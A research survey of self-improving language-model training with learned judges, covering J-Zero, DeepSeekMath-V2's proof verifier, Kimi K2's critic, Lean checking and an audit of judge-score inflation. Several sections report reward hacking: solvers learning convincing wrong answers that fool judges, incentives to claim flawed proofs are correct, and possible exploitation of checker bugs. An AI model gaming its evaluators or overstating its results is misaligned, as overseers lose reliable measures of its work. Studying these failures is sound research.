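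About two-thirds of the smaller model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where its win rate rose from 6.22% to 28.56%. Its creative-writing score rose from 20.83 to 30.36. On Arena-Hard, its win rate rose from 2.5% to 4.8% on difficult requests and from 0.9% to 2.2% in creative writing, still far behind its opponents.

The smaller model was still improving after ten iterations under J-Zero, while R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked after two. In the original R-Zero experiments, Huang, Yu and colleagues found that the same model peaked after three iterations, so exactly when it peaks depends on the set-up. For each method, Chu and colleagues report the last checkpoint before either average began to fall. J-Zero's solver therefore had 150 training steps by the end, but more steps would not have helped the other two methods.

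### How much came from training the judge

J-Zero uses a strong reward model and also keeps training it, so the comparison with R-Zero and G-Zero doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. To separate them, Chu and colleagues ran the method on the 4B model with the judge frozen, and with only one kind of pair at a time.

| Version | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
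| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge trained on solver-proposer pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Judge trained on combined-answer pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Most of the improvement came without training the judge. Training with a frozen judge produced 7.81 of the 9.47 points gained on checkable benchmarks and 6.79 of the 11.23 gained on open-ended ones. Co-training the judge added the remaining 1.66 and 4.44 points, or 18% and 40% of the totals.

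J-Zero still scored well above R-Zero and G-Zero when its judge was frozen. It kept 3.08 points of its 4.74-point lead over R-Zero on checkable benchmarks, and 3.71 points of its 8.15-point lead on open-ended ones. Much of J-Zero's advantage over the earlier methods therefore comes from having a good judge, even a frozen one, and from the rest of its design.

The combined-answer pairs helped more than the other kind, despite their poor start. They may matter most late in training, when most of their labels are right and the solver needs a judge that can recognise better work. Using both kinds worked better than using either alone, but the last three versions differ by at most 2.1 points, and the results don't include a measure of variation between runs.

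### Testing the ceiling

For the first three iterations, the run with a frozen judge kept pace with the full method. It then levelled off, while the full method continued to improve. From this, Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish.

They infer this from the plateau rather than measuring it. A solver could also stop improving because it had learned to exploit a frozen judge's mistakes. In that case, the judge's scores would keep rising while outside graders saw no progress. Under the ceiling explanation, the scores would bunch together, and the judge would become worse at ranking the solver's latest answers. Tracking the spread of the scores and checking those rankings against a stronger judge would help distinguish the two explanations.

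*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports bunching in related training, where reward models often give nearly identical scores to a group of answers, especially late in reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the answers becoming more alike. If so, part of the plateau may come from the solver's loss of variety, which a better judge could not fully restore.

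*RecurSE* (2026) found a similar plateau when training a model to grade answers against rubrics, with a second role auditing the grading. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the auditing, progress stopped early, at 62.7% on one difficult test. A stronger frozen auditor, a separate model with 27 billion parameters, raised this limit to 73.1%. But on HealthBench, the version with the large frozen auditor reached 79.8%, compared with 85.9% when the auditor trained along with the grader.

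Chu and colleagues repeated J-Zero's 4B experiment with a smaller judge, a 3B model from the same Skywork series, and the results are harder to reconcile with a simple ceiling.

| Judge | Checkable, frozen | Checkable, co-trained | Open-ended, frozen | Open-ended, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 52.06 | 52.62 | 19.58 | 22.33 |
| 8B | 52.72 | 54.38 | 16.37 | 20.81 |

On open-ended tasks, the solver did 3.21 points better with the frozen 3B judge, even though larger models in the series generally judge more accurately. That difference is almost as large as the 4.44 points that co-training added with the 8B judge. Either the results vary a good deal between runs, or a judge's general accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much a solver can learn from it. Co-training helped with both judges and on both kinds of benchmark, though, so its benefit is less likely to be only chance.

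The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats it as a general rule that the quality of the evaluator limits every self-improvement loop. It leaves open whether training the evaluator in the same loop makes it more reliable or compounds its biases. J-Zero is evidence that joint training makes the evaluator more reliable, but that evidence covers only ten iterations.

### Must a judge avoid its own scores?

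J-Zero's experiments don't include a judge trained on labels from its own scores, so they don't show how much the central rule matters. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on the same 3B Skywork judge that Chu and colleagues used in their smaller experiment.

The simplest version paired the answers that the judge scored highest and lowest, as Yuan and colleagues had done. The judge's average accuracy on six tests of judging started at 76.0% and ended at 76.0% or 76.1%, depending on which solver wrote the answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.7%. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that this training pushes the two answers' scores further apart even when both answers are correct, so the judge learns to reward superficial differences.

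Their own method, SAVE, still uses the judge's scores but is more selective. The judge learns to predict the average score the current solver will get on each task. Answers that score well above the prediction become good examples, those well below it become bad ones, and the method discards the rest. It also skips any task without examples of both kinds. Suppose the prediction for a task is 2.0 and the answers score 3.5, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4. With a strict enough threshold, the method would keep only the first and last. If the answers scored 2.2, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, it would skip the task, whereas the simple version would still train the judge to prefer the first answer to the last.

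With SAVE, average accuracy rose to 76.7% with one solver and 77.3% with a stronger one. A new solver trained with the improved judge had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.24% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.68% for one trained with the original judge.

Improvement is therefore possible even when training uses the judge's own scores. However, SAVE can only make the judge more consistent with verdicts it already gives confidently. If the judge is confidently wrong about a kind of answer, the filter will keep the mistake. J-Zero's labels can contradict the judge on such answers, provided the labels are right.

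Both methods also depend on fresh answers. When Wang, Wu and colleagues stopped training the stronger solver, the judge's average accuracy reached only 76.5%. As the solver learns, it finds new answers that the judge scores wrongly, and the judge learns from these.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The full title of Chu and colleagues' paper describes J-Zero as self-evolution "from Zero Data", and no human-written tasks or reference answers enter the loop. The judge, however, comes from a series of reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained on 26 million preference pairs. People checked a small share of the labels, using search engines to verify factual claims and a model to run and test code. Language models then labelled many more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled, and an automatic process selected the rest from public collections.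 Ten iterations of J-Zero add about 5,000 pairs, roughly one for every 5,000 that the judge had already been trained on.

R-Zero and G-Zero have no such judge, so their resources and J-Zero's are unequal. J-Zero with a frozen judge is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of co-training.

The supervision in the judge may also explain why the open-ended gains were so large. The Qwen models were base models, not yet post-trained as assistants, and they can learn a good deal about how an assistant should answer from a reward model trained on millions of preferences. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been post-trained. With the same 8B judge, J-Zero raised its open-ended average only from 16.97 to 17.32, and its checkable average from 44.13 to 46.02. J-Zero still did better than R-Zero and G-Zero, but it beat R-Zero by only 0.27 points on open-ended tasks. Llama models have gained less from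 other self-play methods too, so the earlier training may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

The open-ended scores also depend on which models grade the answers. Chu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B for AlpacaEval and for Arena-Hard's difficult requests, and Gemma 4 31B for creative writing. In the G-Zero paper, Huang, Liu and colleagues used a different Qwen model to grade AlpacaEval. The two papers report nearly the same accuracy for the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2024, 10.52% and 10.42%, but its AlpacaEval win rate is 12.93% in one and 8.94% in the other. Chu and colleagues found that training with R-Zero or G-Zero raised this rate to about 18.4%, while Huang, Liu and colleagues found that both methods lowered it slightly.

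J-Zero's gain on AlpacaEval is so large that a change of grader is unlikely to erase it. But the graders may reward some of the same traits as the training judge, and a solver that had learned to produce those traits would score well with both. The gains on checkable benchmarks are more reliable, particularly on IFEval, where fixed rules check whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. The smaller model's IFEval average rose from 47.38 to 58.99.

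Chu and colleagues did not train proposers or solvers larger than eight billion parameters, or models that reason at length before answering. They note that their judge can only output a number. A judge that wrote out its reasons could start from the same model as the proposer and solver and give the solver criticism to learn from, but how to train one inside the loop is an open question.

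## DeepSeekMath-V2, a trained grader of proofs and a check on the grader

J-Zero's judge outputs a number without giving reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained a judge of mathematical proofs that explains its scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues call this judge a verifier and train another model, the meta-verifier, to check its criticisms. The method has no proposer, and its 17,503 problems come from contests collected on the website Art of Problem Solving.

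### A right answer with a wrong proof

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of (a + b)(1/a + 1/b) for positive a and b. A solver writes that swapping a and b leaves the expression unchanged, so the minimum must occur where a = b, and the value there is 2a × 2/a = 4. The answer is right, so a checker that compares final answers would accept it. But the reasoning is invalid, because swapping a and b also leaves 10 − (a − b)² unchanged, and that expression is largest, not smallest, when a = b.

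Other problems, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, have no final answer to compare. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. These models also tend to accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

Models can be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each worth seven points. The model could reach correct final answers, but its written solutions earned only 13 of the 42 points because of their many errors and gaps.

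### Training the judge

An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for the contest problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0. A proof that relied on a published result without proving it could not score 1.

The judge sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists any faults it finds and then gives a score. Its reward at first was

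reward = format × (1 − |judge's score − experts' score|)

where the format term is 1 if the response contains both an assessment and a readable score, and 0 otherwise. Multi-Agent Evolve rewarded its judge for format alone, so this judge has a much stronger reason to be accurate.

However, the experts' score doesn't identify which faults are real. A judge could give the symmetry proof a 0 because of an imaginary arithmetic mistake and still earn the full reward. To prevent this, experts also graded a set of the judge's written assessments, and Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. (The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding had no outside check.) The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 multiplies the judge's reward.

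The table shows how five invented assessments of the symmetry proof would fare, assuming the experts gave the proof 0 and the meta-verifier follows its instructions.

| Judge's assessment | Judge's score | Score accuracy | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry does not put the minimum at a = b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The value at a = b is 2, not 4 (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
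| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The symmetry step is a minor gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The meta-verifier gives the last assessment the top grade because it is instructed to accept any assessment that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. It therefore guards only against invented faults, which leaves the experts' scores as the only guard against missed ones.

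The meta-verifier helped raise the average grade for the judge's assessments from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while the judge's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades itself, so some of the rise may come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues did not train a solver without the meta-verifier, so its effect on the final proofs is unknown.

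### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The solver starts from the judge's weights and trains with GRPO. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-criticism

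The judge scores the proof, and the self-score is accurate to the extent that it matches the judge's score. A meta-verification grade measures the quality of the self-criticism. A response in the wrong format receives no reward.

Suppose the judge gives the symmetry proof a 0. If the solver claims that the proof is perfect, it earns 0. If it gives the proof a 0 and explains why symmetry isn't enough, it earns 0.24. It earns much more by repairing the proof before submitting it. Expanding the expression gives 4 + (a − b)²/(ab), which is never below 4 and equals 4 when a = b. That proof, with an accurate self-assessment, earns the full reward of 1.

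The solver's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but this is true only if the judge notices. If the judge misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a solver that claims success gets a reward of 1, while a solver that admits the flaw gets 0.76. Admitting the flaw doesn't change the proof score, so for a fatal flaw, it raises the expected reward only when the judge would catch the flaw more than half the time. A weak judge would therefore reward the solver for claiming that a false proof is correct, as well as for the proof itself.

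### Labelling new proofs without people

As the solver improves, its mistakes become subtler and the judge is more likely to miss them in a single reading. Training the judge requires proofs with such mistakes, but these proofs are the slowest for people to grade. Shao and colleagues first had the judge assess each proof several times to point the experts toward possible faults. They later automated the whole grading process.

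The judge reads each new proof many times. When a reading reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that reading several times, and the reading counts as confirmed if most of the assessments support it. If enough of the readings with the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out of training.

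Suppose the judge notices a certain subtle flaw in 20% of its readings. One reading misses it 80% of the time, but 16 independent readings all miss it only about 3% of the time. Now suppose the judge also invents a fault in 5% of its readings of correct proofs. Sixteen readings would then raise at least one false objection to 56% of correct proofs. If the meta-verifier throws out nine false objections in ten, this falls to 8%. Requiring two confirmed objections would reduce it to well under 1%. (These numbers are invented, as the paper does not give the settings it used.)

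R-Zero uses the most common answer as the label, but in DeepSeekMath-V2 two confirmed objections can outweigh fourteen approvals. This suits proofs, because one real error makes a proof invalid no matter how many readers miss it.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure. The main risk is a type of flaw that the judge never detects. Extra readings miss it too, so the proof gets a 1 and the judge then trains on that label. The proofs that humans scored early on protect against this only if they include similar flaws.

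Each round trains the judge first and then the solver. From the second round on, the judge starts from a model that combines both skills, so a better solver also gives the next judge a better start. The researchers describe this as a cycle in which each role improves the other. They do not report the judge's accuracy for each round, so it is hard to tell how well the judge kept up with the solver.

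### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then selected the 64 best proofs and rewrote each in response to several assessments, favoring assessments that reported faults. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 assessments.

Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, for 83.3% of the points, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 readings, and when it failed, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. These expert grades are better evidence than its lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems,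 because DeepSeek's own judge graded those problems.

The scores were among the best of 2025, when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also earned 35 of the 42 points at the IMO. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 points on that year's problems, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

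Huang, Tang and colleagues (first published online in November 2025) use a simpler rule and reject a proof if any of several reviews reports an error. They found that a majority vote among the reviews barely helped, since most reviews can miss the same error.

Their most efficient version first reviews the whole proof. If it finds no error, it reviews the proof again with a focus on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as one review reports an error. This catches obvious mistakes with few reviews while still checking more closely for subtle ones.

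They tested the rule on 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted about 34% of the flawed proofs when it read each proof once, and 18% when it did up to seven reviews of progressively smaller parts. The extra reviews also raised the share of correct proofs it rejected from 8% to 15%.

The researchers examined 20 proofs that people had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine of them, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the human graders had missed. Another nine had minor errors, and two of the rejections were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. The rule therefore needs a judge that seldom invents faults, or something like DeepSeek's meta-verifier to filter out baseless objections.

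The method also improved Gemini 3 Pro's solutions to the IMO 2025 problems. When the model revised its proofs in response to 12 reviews of the whole text, its score rose from 13 to 17. With reviews of smaller and smaller parts, the model scored 22 and used a quarter fewer tokens than with whole-text reviews. This was still more than seven times as many tokens as a direct attempt. Most of the gain from 13 to 22 came from one problem, on which the score rose from 0 to 7.

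The researchers suggest training models with this rule but did not do so. In training, each mistaken rejection would penalise the solver for a correct proof, the same problem that led Wilf and colleagues to avoid GRPO.

### Kimi K2's critic

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, grades its own answers against rubrics on tasks that no rule can score. On its Kimi site, the company gives the example of writing a research report.

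According to a summary of the technical report *Kimi K2*, the critic first learned from open-source and in-house preference data. It then compares pairs of the model's answers using several kinds of rubric, some written by people. During reinforcement learning, the model also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot uses these attempts to keep updating the critic.

For example, the model might write two programs, only one of which passes its tests. The tests show which is better independently of the critic, so the critic can learn from its mistakes. The attempts come from the current model, so the critic trains on the kinds of error the model makes now, whereas DeepSeek's human scores are for proofs from earlier models.

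The weakness of Moonshot's approach is that the critic practices on different tasks from the ones it has to judge, so the approach depends on its skill carrying over. Learning to spot a faulty calculation in a program could help the critic find one in a research report, but is less likely to help it decide whether the report asks a good question or leaves out something important.

The three judges differ in their use of outside evidence. DeepSeek's is trained on experts' grades of proofs and of criticisms, although the last rounds add no new expert grades. Kimi K2's is trained throughout with the results of checkers on other tasks. Pessimistic verification adds no outside evidence and only combines an existing model's verdicts more strictly, so its accuracy depends on how well that model already recognises errors.

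### Replacing the judge with a checker

A formal proof in Lean needs no judge, because a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. When DeepSeekMath-V2 appeared, writing proofs this way was often impractical. Huang, Tang and colleagues write that formal systems were far behind systems that wrote proofs in ordinary language. One formal system needed hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens to solve a single Putnam problem.

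That changed quickly in 2026. The mathematician Thomas Hales had led the effort to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. That effort took about 20 years of human work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes using AI to translate proofs into formal language as a practical reality. In September, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

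On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

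Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its conclusion was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. One of them finished in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

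The communities used several checkers because a checker is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be a form of reward hacking. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

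Lean is reliable enough that it could reward a solver without any of DeepSeek's safeguards, but it would give less guidance, because it only accepts or rejects a proof, while DeepSeek's judge can give half marks and explain what is missing. Translation can also hide errors. If an AI system translated the symmetry proof into Lean, it might replace the faulty step with the correct expansion. Lean would accept the result, and a solver rewarded for that would learn to repeat the bad argument. To avoid this, the solver can write the formal proof itself, or a judge can compare the translation with the original.

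### What Lean does not decide

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive", which makes the statement false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

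That slip would soon be noticed, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. In self-play, a solver might earn many rewards from such statements, and a proposer rewarded for provable theorems might learn to write more of them.

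Long statements are hard for people to check too. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The same post examines OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers that month. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

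The Riemann hypothesis was a better case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The people who wrote that statement were therefore not trying to make a particular proof succeed. A theorem that a proposer has just invented has no such history, so someone has to judge whether its formal statement matches the intended meaning.

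Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving, as Bailey and colleagues found when their proposer drifted toward unhelpful theorems. The same question arises for mathematics as a whole. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) respond to calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They support a careful, coordinated effort but think a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

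How much work remains after a checker verifies a proof also depends on what people want from the proof. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, which formal proofs strengthen. Others want to know why a theorem is true, which is hard to learn from 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but its new ideas still had to be explained.

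## An audit of what self-play does to a judge

Lean can replace a judge only when the task has a formal statement. Loops that rely on a judge usually have no such checker, so rising scores may not mean better answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far scores can diverge from correctness by using problems with known answers and hiding those answers from the judge.

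The problems came from GSM8K, the school mathematics collection, and had whole-number answers. The loop had no proposer and ran for two rounds of 128 problems each. Qwen3-4B answered each training problem four times and then judged its own answers. The judge received the problem, the solver's reasoning and its final answer, but not the correct answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted to answers it had rejected.

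A program then checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate test problems against the correct answers. This hidden check never influenced training, so the solver could not learn to exploit it.

### What goes into a pass rate

The judge's pass rate is the share of all answers that it accepts. It depends on the solver's accuracy a, the judge's true-positive rate t (the share of right answers it accepts) and its false-positive rate f:

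pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, the solver got 20.9% of the test problems right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so its pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. The table shows these results as counts per 1,000 answers, and how the counts changed after training in one of three runs.

| | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
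|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 209 | 201 | 791 | 515 | 716 |
| After training | 202 | 195 | 798 | 723 | 918 |

Averaged over the three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. All of the increase came from wrong answers that the judge passed, and the pass rate ended about 0.74 above accuracy. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model had nearly mastered the test.

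The judge also lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference t − f, which Zhou calls discrimination, fell from 0.31 to 0.06 in the run shown. A judge with zero discrimination accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

### The effect of the judge's reward

Zhou ran a control that kept the data and the training algorithm but rewarded answers for matching the correct one. The gap barely moved, and accuracy rose by three points. When the judge supplied the reward, its pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not DPO itself. The control also shows that such short training could teach the solver very little even with a perfect reward, so the flat accuracy alone is weak evidence about whether a judge can teach.

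A model that judges itself can become more lenient as its weights change, as happened in Meta-Rewarding. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. With an eight-billion-parameter model as both solver and judge, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. The judge stayed the same within each comparison, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

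The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so the solver had not simply learned to write longer answers. These wrong answers were well-organised solutions with arithmetic mistakes rather than surface tricks, which can also fool judges, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows.

### How much depends on low accuracy

Qwen3-4B can solve far more than a fifth of these problems. Zhou kept its accuracy low by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a brief answer in a fixed format. With reasoning on, the model started at 83.6% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time, and the judge slightly underestimated this accuracy.

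The judge was still unreliable with reasoning on. After training, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers, although there were fewer of them to accept.

Zhou expresses this dependence as an upper bound of 1 − a on the gap. The bound follows from the definitions, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, so it holds for any judge and the experiments could not have contradicted it. They do show how close the gap can come to its limit. It reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791 for the four-billion-parameter model, and 0.620 out of 0.680 for the eight-billion one. With reasoning on, it reached about half of its limit.

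Suppressing a model's reasoning is artificial, but low accuracy is common on hard tasks. Zhou also had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with its reasoning on, and checked them with hidden unit tests. About 30% of the programs were correct, and the model's own verdicts overstated this by 28 points before any training.

Self-play can also keep the solver's accuracy low by design. R-Zero and SCOPE reward a proposer for tasks on which the solver does only moderately well, and some other methods reward even harder tasks. If the solver is right half the time, a judge can overstate the solver's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Zhou's experiments had no proposer, so they don't show how large the gap would become with one.

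Inflation isn't inevitable even when accuracy is low. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as solver and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Answers also grew much longer in those three runs, so length may have helped persuade this judge. Inflation was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, probably because that judge started out much stricter, accepting only 13% of wrong answers.

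### An older pattern

Researchers had measured this kind of failure before judges wrote verdicts in words. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a solver trains too hard against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and used those proxies to supply the reward.

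As optimisation continued, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues related the gold score to d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. When the method simply picked the best of n answers according to the proxy, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

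gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, it climbs to 1 at d = 2 and is back at zero by d = 4. Larger proxies allowed a higher peak. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods such as DPO, which Zhou used.

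The number of preferences behind the proxy matters too, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that its benefit grows very slowly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence allowed from the original model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

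√min(log M, K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, provided K is large enough. Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

Zhou's solver had no early period of improvement, but a judge's reward can produce one when the solver has room to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, starting from the base version and letting it write out its reasoning. The reward was the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the true answers. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the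 only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The decline can also begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 separate examples fell from 50% to 33%.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

Zhou showed the solver's answers from before and after training to judges that were not used in training. If the solver had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught its mistakes.

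| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the solver's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

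Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, including a judge more than three times the solver's size. The increase was smallest for the Llama judge, but it also accepted fewer of the right answers (65% instead of 75%), so it was hardly better than the others at separating right from wrong.

A panel that accepts an answer only when judges from all three model families accept it still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Three judges with these individual false-positive rates would pass 47% even if their mistakes were independent. So most of the panel's failure comes from how lenient each judge had become, and a smaller part comes from the judges accepting the same wrong answers. But training against one judge had made all three more lenient, which independent mistakes would not explain.

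Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Accuracy did not change. Rentschler and Roberts also tried a panel, averaging the verdicts of four models, and saw the same late collapse.

### Why a panel cannot correct a shared weakness

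Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a solver's wrong answers look clumsy and half look convincing. Each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the convincing ones, or 55% overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 0.55³, or about 17%, of the time. But all three are likely to accept the convincing answers, so the real figure is

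(0.2³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 0.37

If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises to 0.9³, or 73%. A majority vote does no better, since its false-positive rate would rise from 54% to 97%. (These numbers are invented.)

Zhou proves that this happens under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. As wrong answers become more plausible, the panel can only become more likely to accept them. Stricter judges would reject more of them but also reject right answers that look no more plausible. The proof assumes that the judges differ only in how they react to plausibility, plus some independent noise. A judge that redoes the arithmetic doesn't fit that assumption and could correct the others.

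Evidence from outside self-play suggests that models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on existing tests. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

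Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labelled. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

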